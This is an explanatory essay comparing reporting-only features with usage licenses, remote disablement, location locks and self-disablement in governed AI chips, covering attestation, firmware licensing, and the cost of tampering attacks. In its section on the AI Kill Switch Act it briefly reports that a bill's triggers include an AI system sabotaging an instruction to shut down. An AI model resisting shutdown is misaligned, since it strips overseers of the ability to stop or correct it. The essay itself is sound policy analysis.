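# Off-Switches and Usage Licenses versus Reporting-Only Features in AI Chips

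## What AI chips are and why states want control over them after sale

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic for artificial intelligence at very high speed. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China, but it has had trouble tracking chips once a lawful buyer has them. Researchers and legislators have therefore proposed building features into the chip that would give a government some control over it after the sale. Some would provide proof of facts about the chip, such as its location or how much work it has done, and leave any punishment to governments. Others would stop the chip when a permit expires, a command arrives or someone tampers with it. A *governed chip* is an AI chip with either kind of feature. An *off-switch* is any feature that can stop or slow a chip against its holder's wishes.

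### What the chips do and who can make them

Training a large AI model means repeatedly multiplying enormous tables of numbers and adjusting the model slightly each time. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at once. Examples include Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google's tensor processing units. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) takes its definition of an AI chip from American export rules, which consider total performance, performance density (roughly, performance for the chip's size) and whether the seller markets the chip for data centers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up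 less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000.

Frontier training, the training of models at the edge of current capability, involves so much arithmetic that it needs many thousands of these chips. A model's performance has tended to improve as a power law in the computation, data and parameters (adjustable numbers) that go into it, so each further gain of the same proportion requires multiplying those inputs. Developers have increased the computation in the largest runs more than fourfold a year over the past decade. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of an H100, would need 10^11 seconds, or some 3,200 years, to do that many. A hundred thousand such chips would need 10^6 seconds, just under twelve days,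 if none ever had to wait for data.

Chips training a model together have to wait for one another because they constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers connect them with very fast links and usually put them in the same building or campus. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, measures data centers in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one H100. The leading sites of mid-2024 had about 100,000 units, and Epoch projected 1.4 million for the largest site of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2. The largest sites can draw over 1,000 megawatts, which Epoch compares to the needs of a mid-sized city.

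Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track AI chips rather than large data centers. Tens of thousands of data centers exist, and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. Newer training methods also let several distant sites work on one model, so a violator could spread the work among smaller sites.

Chips also suit regulation because a government can withhold them. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but very few companies can make an advanced chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the main ingredients: logic, which does the calculating; high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. TSMC of Taiwan makes the logic and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication, by Epoch AI's estimate, and it depends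 on the Dutch firm ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. A government that wants a new feature in every such chip therefore has to persuade or compel only a handful of companies, most of them in the United States or allied countries.

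Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. The world total had reached about 20 million H100 equivalents by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the total and that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, although its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports. Features that Nvidia builds into its own chips do not affect Huawei's.

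### Firmware, keys, signatures and attestation

Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Someone who rewrites it may be able to make the chip report false readings or skip a check, so a governed chip should run only firmware that its maker has approved, which the chip can verify using digital signatures.

A signature depends on two mathematically linked keys, both very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The owner computes a signature from a message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the message. The test fails if even one character of the message has changed, and nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message.

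Secure boot applies the idea to firmware. The manufacturer signs each version and stores its public key in chip memory that the owner cannot alter. Whenever the chip starts up, it checks the signature and stops if the check fails. This feature is already common in personal computers.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or activity. To sign it, the chip needs its own private key. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate the key pair internally, so that the private key never exists outside it, and that a registry record the public key and the chip's owner. An outsider can then look up the public key and use it to tell the real chip from an impostor. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) summarizes how the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, names the three roles in this process, which are attester, verifier and relying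 party. Under an export license, for example, the chip would be the attester, the manufacturer might run a checking service as the verifier, and a trade ministry would be the relying party that acts on the result.

A signed statement stays valid indefinitely, so a data center could record its chips' signed replies, sell the chips, and answer every later inquiry with the recording. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, with each inquiry. The chip has to return its statement with a signature over both the statement and the nonce, so a recording fails because it contains an old nonce. A verifier that also times the reply can estimate how far away the chip is. Several such measurements from servers in known places give *location verification*, a check on roughly where the chip is.

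All of this depends on keeping the chip's private key secret. An owner who extracts the key can load it into another device and use that device to impersonate the chip from any location. H100s already contain a private key that could be used for attestation, but Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states.

A genuine signature also does not make a statement true, because a security module will correctly sign corrupted input, as O'Gara and colleagues warn. That input could come, for instance, from the H100's counters for arithmetic operations and memory traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers these counters the cheapest way to measure a chip's use but also the weakest against an adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware.

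A chip that stores a regulator's public key can also check that a permit or shutdown order really comes from the regulator, much as it checks its firmware. O'Gara and colleagues regard secure boot as an extreme case of restricting a chip, since a chip with unapproved firmware does not start. Some proposals move these jobs to a separate processor. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), for example, is a security processor that would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip. A chip that can stop working on command or without a permit therefore needs much the same components as one that can only report, plus some means of stopping.

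### Conditions on buyers and conditions between rivals

Under export controls, one state sets the conditions, and foreign buyers accept them or go without the chips. The American rules depend on officials being able to check after a sale who is using a chip and for what, detect when it passes through a third country, and keep restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud. Ansari points out that the rules don't give officials any of these abilities.

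The main worry is smuggling. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and an indictment of November 2025 alleged shipments through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites at least eight networks with transactions above $100 million each, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports. These are allegations and a bill sponsor's figures, so more independent evidence is needed. Grunewald and Fist, cited by Epoch AI, estimate with significant uncertainty that over 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips reached China in 2024. Congress has responded with several bills, including the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification. Congressional leaders have cleared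 it for inclusion in the annual defense legislation, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Honest buyers might also benefit from such a feature. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip owners could show at low cost that their chips have not moved, and that a government with reliable location data would have less reason to extend its export controls to third countries.

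Under a treaty on AI, rivals such as the United States and China would accept conditions on each other, as in arms control. For example, they could agree not to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Proposals for such a treaty are still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, according to Ansari. The possible violator would be a state that holds the chips, employs the engineers and controls the buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider the most advanced state actors, with physical access to the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on defeating the checks. They want mechanisms that make a violation orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

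How strong the security has to be depends on how much a violator will spend and how much it wants to avoid being caught. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale from earlier work by Aarne and others. In a "minimally adversarial" context, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covert context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an open context, they spend heavily and do not care who knows. Organized smuggling seems covert on this scale. A treaty party could start as a covert violator and become an open one in a *breakout*, when it deliberately abandons the agreement's limits.

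Parties to a treaty may also distrust the feature itself. A buyer who distrusts an American chip can decline it, but a treaty partner has to believe that the feature does exactly what its designers claim. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They expect that sufficiently suspicious states may insist on a new design that the parties develop together, with a justification for each design choice.

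Chips can depart from the agreed design during manufacturing, so Aarne and Petrie want inspectors in the factory and intensive tests on a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If a saboteur adds *n* altered devices to production and inspectors sample a share *p*, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a thousand altered devices and a share of one in a thousand, the chance is about 63%, and inspectors would still have to detect the alteration. The parties would also have to track chips without the feature, both older stock and any made on a secret production line.

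Those older chips matter because new features spread slowly. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Ansari also finds that the features a treaty would need most are the least mature.

In either setting, the designers of a governed chip must choose whether it should only report or also have a way to be shut off. A *reporting-only chip* can prove facts about itself to outsiders but has no feature meant to stop it. If such a chip reveals a diversion, an exporting state must respond with prosecutions, sanctions or a refusal to sell more, and a treaty partner must respond with whatever diplomatic, economic or military means it has. An off-switch builds part of the response into the chip, and a key holder or a fixed rule determines when it takes effect.

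## Reporting, licensing, remote shutdown and self-disablement told apart

"Kill switch" can refer to several designs, which differ in what triggers the stop, who can cause it, and what the chip does if no outside message reaches it. The last difference matters most when the owner is unwilling to cooperate, because the owner controls the building and the network and can block messages to the chip.

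Existing classifications can hide these differences. Ansari, for instance, sorts twenty hardware mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and puts licensing under verification but embedded off-switches and remote disablement under enforcement. Yet in Ansari's descriptions all three work in much the same way, by slowing or stopping the chip when nobody renews its authorization. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each block would prevent essential operations unless it received up-to-date approval. Despite the paper's title, this is a *usage license*, a signed digital permit that lets a chip run for a set time or amount of computation.

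The table below applies the three questions to six designs. *Remote disablement* means stopping a chip by sending it a command. A *location lock* stops a chip that cannot show it is in a permitted place. *Self-disablement* means that a chip shuts itself down when its sensors detect tampering.

| Design | What triggers the stop | Who can cause it | If no message arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting-only chip | Nothing on the chip | Nobody, through the chip | It keeps working, but outsiders notice the missing reports |
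| Usage license | The permitted time or computation runs out | The license issuer, by withholding the next license | It stops when the current license runs out |
| Remote disablement | A signed stop command | Whoever holds the signing key | It keeps working |
| Location lock | The chip cannot show that it is near a trusted server | Whoever runs the servers, moves the chip or cuts the connection | It stops or enters a restricted mode |
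| Fixed on-chip rule | A user attempts a forbidden computation | The rule's authors, together with the user who breaks it | It keeps working within the rule |
| Self-disablement | Sensors detect tampering | Anyone who can disturb the enclosure | It keeps working unless the sensors detect tampering |

### Why silence matters

Remote disablement is probably what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch", but an owner who expects a stop command can easily defeat it by disconnecting the chip or filtering its traffic. For this reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a license that expires is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The owner of a licensed chip gains nothing by blocking messages, because the chip needs a message to keep running. The disadvantage is that a regulator who wants to stop the chip has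 to wait for its license to expire, which may be months away.

Location locks also disable chips that fail to report their location. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends tamper-resistant tracking, such that chips must securely attest to their location "in order to function". That condition makes the tracking an off-switch. A reporting-only chip can measure location in the same way, but if someone smuggles it abroad, the result is a suspicious report or a gap in the reports, whereas a locked chip stops working.

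The operators of the trusted servers can also shut down an individual chip by ignoring its requests. Petrie and colleagues suggest making requests anonymous, so that an operator would not know which ones to ignore, but they concede that the operator could refuse to answer any request that does not identify its sender. They also suggest having chips trust servers run by several states, which would make it harder for any one state to disable them.

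Self-disablement needs no message. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper sensors and their response separate from the other electronics so that nobody could trigger them remotely. The response might only erase the chip's secret keys, or it might also destroy the chip. A reporting-only chip could erase just its keys after an attack, so that it could still compute but no longer sign reports. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider it sufficient for verification if tampering with many devices could not go unnoticed. They want permanent disablement only where the chip has to guarantee something about its future use.

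An off-switch doesn't have to stop a chip completely. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from the research organization RAND in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its computing performance. At that speed, a training run that should take twelve days would take more than three years. This would effectively stop frontier training, though the chip would remain useful for small jobs. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) favors slowing chips by degrees, on the grounds that many threats do not require a complete halt and that a shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system.

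### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, which US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026, uses "kill switch" in a different sense. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

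Anadolu Agency reports that the bill would generally cover systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Possible triggers for an order include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended AI conduct that causes at least ten deaths. The company would carry out the order itself, for example by cutting off users or reducing the system's computing power. The government would get no direct access to the company's servers. The bill had not passed either chamber when Anadolu Agency reported on it in July.

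The bill would not add anything to chips. A company could obey an order to shut down one model and use the same chips for another model an hour later. The bill relies on companies to obey, under threat of fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, and is aimed mainly at AI systems that escape human control. A chip off-switch is aimed at owners who disobey, such as smugglers or foreign states, whom American fines might never reach.

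### Rules for everyone and decisions about one device

The flexHEG proposal, from a three-part series of reports commissioned by the British research-funding agency ARIA, shows how closely reporting and enforcement can be linked. Its security processor, or "guarantee processor", would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read the data and instructions passing in and out, encrypt data and sign statements. Users could then combine statements from many devices into a single claim, for instance that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount.

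Petrie and colleagues would also use these statements to show that something did not happen, such as a secret training run. If a data center's signed records of permitted jobs and idle time account for all of its computing capacity over a month, its chips had no capacity left for such a run that month. The records would not rule out a run on chips elsewhere.

A processor in this position can block work as well as record it. If it can count the operations in a training run, it can refuse the next operation once the count reaches a limit. Petrie and colleagues expect that devices could usually enforce a rule about any claim they can check themselves, though enforcement is somewhat harder to build. The same hardware could therefore go from reporting to enforcing with a firmware change. This is still a proposal. Ansari rates it as needing research and development, and Petrie and colleagues think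 early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

Aarne and Petrie, who wrote the part of the series on international security, distinguish verification from two kinds of enforcement. A reporting-only chip offers only verification. One kind of enforcement is a *ruleset*, which binds all users alike. For example, every device might block training above a set amount of computation unless the model passes certain safety checks. The other is a *discretionary mechanism*, which lets an authority restrict a particular user's devices, including for reasons the devices cannot detect, such as a failed audit or a theft.

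Fixed on-chip rules count as rulesets, while remote commands and usage licenses for particular devices are discretionary. Location locks fall somewhere in between because, as Aarne and Petrie note, the servers' owner would have some say over where chips can run but need not be able to treat devices in the same place differently.

Rulesets are attractive because a user can know in advance what the chip will block, but they are hard to write. The program would have to tell a dangerous computation from a harmless one using only technical information available on the chip. A model that searches software for security holes does much the same computation whether its user wants to repair the holes or exploit them. A license issuer can consider outside facts such as the user's purpose, but can also withhold a license for bad reasons or for no reason.

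Rules that treat everyone equally on paper can still target one party. Aarne and Petrie point out that a group of states could write a rule that slows one type of chip or model, knowing that a particular rival is its main user. They also propose that each version of the rules expire after perhaps three months, to make users install the latest one. If the states cannot agree on a new version or an extension, every device locks down. An expiring ruleset is then effectively a usage license for everyone at once, except that its issuers cannot easily single out one owner.

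Petrie and colleagues suggest softening this with a "baseline ruleset", which would always allow small-scale computing and certain workloads that the authorities have approved as safe. This might not much reassure a state that relies on large AI models, because after a lockdown it could still run small jobs and approved models but couldn't do frontier training.

Owners could also use the mechanism to restrict themselves. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which an owner commits its devices to a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot cancel early. Two rivals could make matching commitments without letting anyone else write rules for them. Such a chip still has an off-switch, since it may block something the owner later wants to do, but the owner chose the restriction and nobody else can extend it.

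### Firmware updates as a latent off-switch

Petrie and colleagues say that a flexHEG configured only for verification would give states no new coercive power. This seems right while the configuration lasts, but firmware can change, and the chip's buyer usually does not write it.

A chip sold without an off-switch could acquire one later through a firmware update. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware may be able to make existing accelerators require occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes such a scheme, in which the chip counts its work against a licensed allowance and halts when the allowance reaches zero. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes similar licensing as a "pause button" for hardware already in operation.

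A reporting chip needs secure boot so that its reports can be trusted, but secure boot also gives control of the firmware to whoever holds the signing key. This is normally the manufacturer, whose government might order it to sign a restrictive version. Rollback protection may then prevent an owner who installs that version from going back, because the chip stores a minimum version number and won't start older firmware. Petrie and Aarne note that an update can also change how the chip accepts later updates, including who has to approve them.

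A chip that needs regular updates to keep running has an off-switch from the day of sale, even if every update so far has only fixed bugs. The people who sign the updates can stop the chip by not signing any more of them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or else block the AI chip.

A chip could also keep running without updates but automatically install any it receives, so a single update could add an off-switch. An owner worried about this could block incoming traffic, but that might also block the inquiries the chip has to answer when it reports.

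A manufacturer could promise never to sign a restrictive update, but buyers would have trouble checking this. Anyone who has a signature can prove it exists by producing it. To prove that nobody has signed a particular kind of update, Petrie and Aarne think the manufacturer would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key. Without that evidence, a suspicious state could reasonably assume that the manufacturer has already signed a restrictive version and is keeping it in reserve.

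### The ratchet and the limits of refusal

Letting the owner refuse updates removes much of this danger. Aarne and Petrie discuss this as a *ratchet*, an arrangement in which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to make updates optional, since owners will then install only those that leave them better off. Their example starts with very strict rules. After a major AI incident, states might ban all computing workloads above a moderate size and then add exceptions over time. A reporting-only chip starts with no restrictions, and its owner can keep it that way by refusing any update that would add them.

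The drawback is that nobody can force an owner to fix a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie give the example of firmware that fails to block everything it should. If the chip enforces restrictions, its owner has good reason to leave such a gap open. Adding a new enforcement mechanism would also require the owner's consent, even if AI turned out to be riskier than the parties had expected.

Refusing a firmware update does less damage when the chip only reports. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient for attestation because the signed statement shows which set of guarantees it refers to. Other states would see that an owner was still using old firmware and could give its reports less weight or ask for an inspection.

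I would not extend this to the worst flaws, though. 

If a flaw exposes the chip's private key, the owner can refuse a firmware update and hide the refusal by signing a false statement that the chip has the latest firmware.

Manufacturers could also make a new license requirement harder to refuse by putting it in the same update as an urgent security fix. The owner would then have to choose between a chip that attackers can break into and one that somebody else can stop. To refuse only the license requirement, an owner needs to be able to read the update and get the security fix separately. Petrie and colleagues want the whole flexHEG design to be open source and auditable, which would help owners read the update but not necessarily get the fix separately.

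A manufacturer might instead leave the chip alone and refuse to supply security fixes, spare parts or replacements. Aarne and Petrie list a block on further chip sales among the penalties that could back up verification. These measures can hurt the owner, especially after a few years, when chips have failed and known flaws have accumulated. But they are not off-switches, because the chip keeps working without any contact with the manufacturer, and the owner can look for help elsewhere.

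If a chip depends on software that must regularly obtain the manufacturer's permission to run, the arrangement is a usage license, even if the manufacturer calls it a support contract. Commercial versions already exist. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, which makes some processor features depend on a license.

### What "reporting-only" has to guarantee

A chip is reporting-only only if it keeps working at full speed on the firmware it already has, with no expiry date and no need to contact anyone. Its owner must be able to examine and refuse any update, and no later update may remove that right. A flexHEG that only verifies would not qualify if it also had to install new firmware every three months.

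The right of refusal cannot depend on ordinary firmware, because an update could remove that right. Petrie and Aarne observe that specific commitments about future updates are possible only if nobody can modify some part of the guarantee logic. The parties would have to inspect that part before relying on it, and they could not fix any mistakes they found later.

Secure boot is compatible with these conditions as long as the firmware already on the chip remains acceptable, because an owner who doesn't change the firmware never encounters the restriction.

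A stricter approach would give the reporting processor no physical means of interfering with the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne consider plugging a separate processor into a spare server slot, where it could take measurements without sitting on the chip's main data path. However, they warn that an attacker may find these measurements easier to fake. The AI chip would also still run its manufacturer's firmware, so the chip's owner would need the same right to refuse updates to that firmware.

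## How a usage license works inside a chip

Researchers usually call usage licenses for chips *offline licensing*, since a chip can check a license without connecting to a server. Two American research organizations, RAND and CNAS, proposed it for AI chips in January 2024. CNAS's version (2024) was a hardened security module that would block any chip that lacked valid firmware or, where the rules required one, an up-to-date license.

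James Petrie then worked out two designs in more detail. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes firmware that could add licensing to chips already in use. His later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes new circuits for future chips. Both designs have the components that O'Gara and colleagues consider the core of any licensing scheme: a license that permits some amount of work, a meter that tracks the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the permitted work runs out.

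### The license cycle

In the design for future chips, one cycle goes as follows:

1. The chip generates a nonce (a random number for one use only) and gives it to its owner, who passes it to the authorizer. This might be a national regulator or a treaty body.
2. If the authorizer approves, it uses its private key to sign a license for that nonce and sends the license back.
3. The chip uses the authorizer's public key to check the signature, and checks that the license fits the current nonce.
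4. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance, a stored number that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
5. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance.
6. At zero the chip halts until it receives another license.

The owner relays the messages but cannot forge a license. The nonce stops the owner from reusing an old license, just as it prevents the replay of old attestations.

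This reuse protection fails if a nonce repeats, so the paper estimates how likely that is. It assumes a million chips with 1,000 licensing circuits each, and two licenses per circuit per day for five years. Those factors give about 3.65 trillion licenses, but the paper reports 36 trillion, which would require 10,000 circuits per chip. The mistake makes no practical difference because a 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10^26 with the corrected count and 1 in 10^25 with the paper's.

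License checking is in one respect easier to secure than attestation. A reporting chip has to keep a private key secret, whereas a chip that checks licenses needs only the authorizer's public key. It still has to be impossible for the owner to substitute a different public key, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would have the manufacturer build the key into the circuit permanently. (Nobody could then replace it if a thief obtained the matching private key.)

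The authorizer learns from a license request that somebody wants to run a chip, but not what the chip has been computing. A random nonce doesn't identify the chip either, so the authorizer would have to limit each owner to the number of licenses that its declared chips need. To decide whether an owner deserves a renewal, the authorizer has to rely on other evidence, such as inspections or the signed reports of a reporting chip. Petrie suggests that the authorizer could also ask for the owner's identity, location and purpose, though an owner can lie about these.

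### Why the chip stops by default

A usage license works like a dead man's switch on a train, which applies the brakes unless the driver keeps holding down a handle or pedal. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, licenses work this way because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection.

Once smuggled chips have used up their allowance, the smuggler has to ask the regulator for more, which, as Petrie points out, means submitting a false application. The regulator has to recognize that the application is false, but it doesn't have to find the chips.

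The same mechanism can pause many chips at once. If a developer discovered that a common way of training AI led to very dangerous capabilities, regulators could withhold licenses from everyone while they decided what to do, and no message would have to reach any chip.

The disadvantage is that a chip stops in the same way whether the authorizer has refused a license or a broken undersea cable has blocked the request. An honest owner whose requests don't get through will eventually lose the use of the chips.

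### Renewal without an internet connection

Licensing can still work in air-gapped data centers, which have no network link to the outside, because the chip checks the license locally. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that renewal can wait until the site has a connection or someone delivers the license physically. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also describes delivery on physical media.

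Petrie's two designs differ in how often the chips' owner must send data to the regulator. In the firmware design, each license names a particular chip by its permanent device ID, so the owner can send a list of IDs once, by email or through a web portal, and afterwards only has to receive licenses. In the design for future chips, the owner must send a fresh set of nonces before receiving each set of licenses.

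*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts the amount of data at about 10 kilobytes per chip. A 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes, so 1,000 licensing circuits would produce 16 kilobytes and 10,000 would produce 160 kilobytes. With 1,000 circuits per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have to export about 1.6 gigabytes for each renewal, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

The paper acknowledges that operators of air-gapped sites may still object, because outgoing data could be used to smuggle secrets out. Nonces are random numbers, and well-encrypted data also looks random, so a guard who inspected the memory stick could not tell them apart. The operator would need some other assurance that the chips export only nonces.

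### Adding licenses to existing chips through firmware

Petrie wanted a design that manufacturers could deploy within a year, ideally through a firmware update to chips they had already sold. Each license is a small signed file with a device ID, a license number and an allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that set the pace of a chip's work. When the chip starts up or its allowance runs out, it checks its memory for a license that has a valid signature, the right device ID and a higher number than any license it has used before. If it finds one, it records the number and starts counting down the new allowance. If not, it displays an error message and does no computation.

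Here the rising license number replaces the nonce, so the chip can reject an old license without requesting anything from the authorizer.

The chip needs a few hardware features to make licensing secure. Firmware verification, which secure boot performs, stops the owner from installing firmware that never checks for a license. Rollback protection stops the owner from installing the manufacturer's older firmware, which has a valid signature but no license check. Secure non-volatile memory keeps its contents without power and prevents the owner from changing them. If the owner could restore this memory to an earlier state, the chip would accept old licenses as new.

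Petrie infers from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 has all of these. The brief mentions code authentication and rollback protection, and rollback protection requires secure memory to store the minimum firmware version. The brief doesn't specify how much of that memory is still free. Petrie would record used licenses in eFuses, tiny links that the chip can blow but never restore. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them left.

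If a chip lacks suitable memory, it could instead generate a request containing random data each time it starts, and wait for the regulator to sign it. Petrie's later design uses a similar cycle. The chip no longer has to remember old licenses, but it also can't start from a license that its owner received weeks earlier.

Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept for the license would take three months and a more robust version six. He thinks this is probably simpler than limiting cryptocurrency mining, as Nvidia did on some of its products in 2021. That firmware had to distinguish mining from other work, while a license only has to switch the whole chip on or off.

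The main weakness is that the scheme depends on a few components. If one signed release contains a flaw that lets owners avoid the license check, any chip whose rollback counter still permits that release can keep using it indefinitely. Physical attacks on the meter, the memory or the halting mechanism are also possible. Petrie expects these attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but he does not claim the design is fully secure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates firmware licensing as easy to implement and low in tamper resistance.

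### Building thousands of security blocks into new chips

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* tries to remove these single points of failure. Each of the chip's thousands of security blocks would go through the license cycle separately, with its own nonce and allowance.

Each block would also do a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work. For example, a block might be a switch that sends data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Without a license, the switch stops, the data does not arrive, and the computation goes wrong. Other blocks might do some of the chip's addition. The wiring that collects nonces and hands out licenses needs much less protection, because someone who tampered with it could keep licenses from arriving but could not create a valid one.

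The blocks would take up little space. The paper bases its estimate on an existing circuit that checks signatures with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, this comes to about 36,000 transistors. A random number generator can add as few as 70 more, and the paper allows about 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

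An attacker would have to defeat the blocks one by one without damaging the useful circuits next to them. The paper says in one place that the attacker must defeat every block and in another that defeating a majority is enough. The number required presumably depends on how well the chip can work without some of its parts. Either way, the attacker has to succeed thousands of times per chip. Brief electrical disturbances are usually unreliable even against one circuit, and physically editing circuits is slow and delicate.

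The paper mainly considers an attack by a secret non-state project that has about $1 billion and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows $100,000 per chip, so high cost alone might not prevent an attack. The design also has to make attacks slow and unreliable. A few unlocked chips matter little, because frontier training needs thousands of them. A state with physical access to the chips would be much harder to stop, and the paper treats resistance to one as a more ambitious goal.

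Ansari sees a weakness in the layout because the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. The paper proposes placing the security transistors right beside the circuits they control, so that a careless edit would ruin both. It also suggests adding a conventional secure enclosure.

Redundancy helps less against a flaw that all the blocks share. If mathematicians broke the signature method, or the circuit contained a design error, one technique might open every block on every chip. The paper therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block. Some would use different signature methods, including ones meant to withstand quantum computers, and some would use no cryptography. Each block without cryptography would hold a long secret number that the authorizer also has, and a license would have to contain whichever digits the block specifies.

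This variety makes the chip harder to design and test, and a faulty block could stop a legitimate owner's chip. The paper argues that chipmakers already manage this risk for the many other ready-made circuits in their products. It also proposes that auditors take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes.

### How long a license should last

A shorter license limits what an owner can do after the authorizer stops renewing it, but leaves less time to repair a broken connection. O'Gara and colleagues list how much use each license should allow as an open research question. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that licenses should last long enough ("e.g., days") to restore communication by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device.

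Both of Petrie's designs limit how much work a chip can do rather than setting an end date. The example license in the firmware paper allows 10^15 clock cycles. At an assumed two billion cycles a second, it would last 500,000 seconds, or just under six days of running time. The security blocks count operations instead, so an idle chip uses none of its allowance as long as it stays switched on. Its owner could save the allowance for later, and a regulator that stopped issuing licenses would not know exactly when the last chip would halt. A fixed end date would require a clock on the chip that the owner could not stop or set back.

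Suppose, for example, that each license allows a week of full-speed work, and that the authorizer sends the next one whenever the chip has a week left. The chip's allowance then varies between one week and two. The owner has at least a week to restore a failed connection, even if it fails just before a renewal, but the chip can run for another two weeks if the authorizer decides to stop it just after a renewal.

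The table extends this to other license lengths. Its figures are for an operator who starts a forbidden training run right after the last renewal, using chips that each do 10^15 operations a second. The last two columns show how the work the chips could still do compares to 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

| Work per license | Outage the chips can outlast | Running time after the last renewal | Share of 10^26 operations, 10,000 chips | Share of 10^26 operations, 100,000 chips |
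|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 2 days | 1.7% | 17% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 14 days | 12% | 121% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 52% | 518% |
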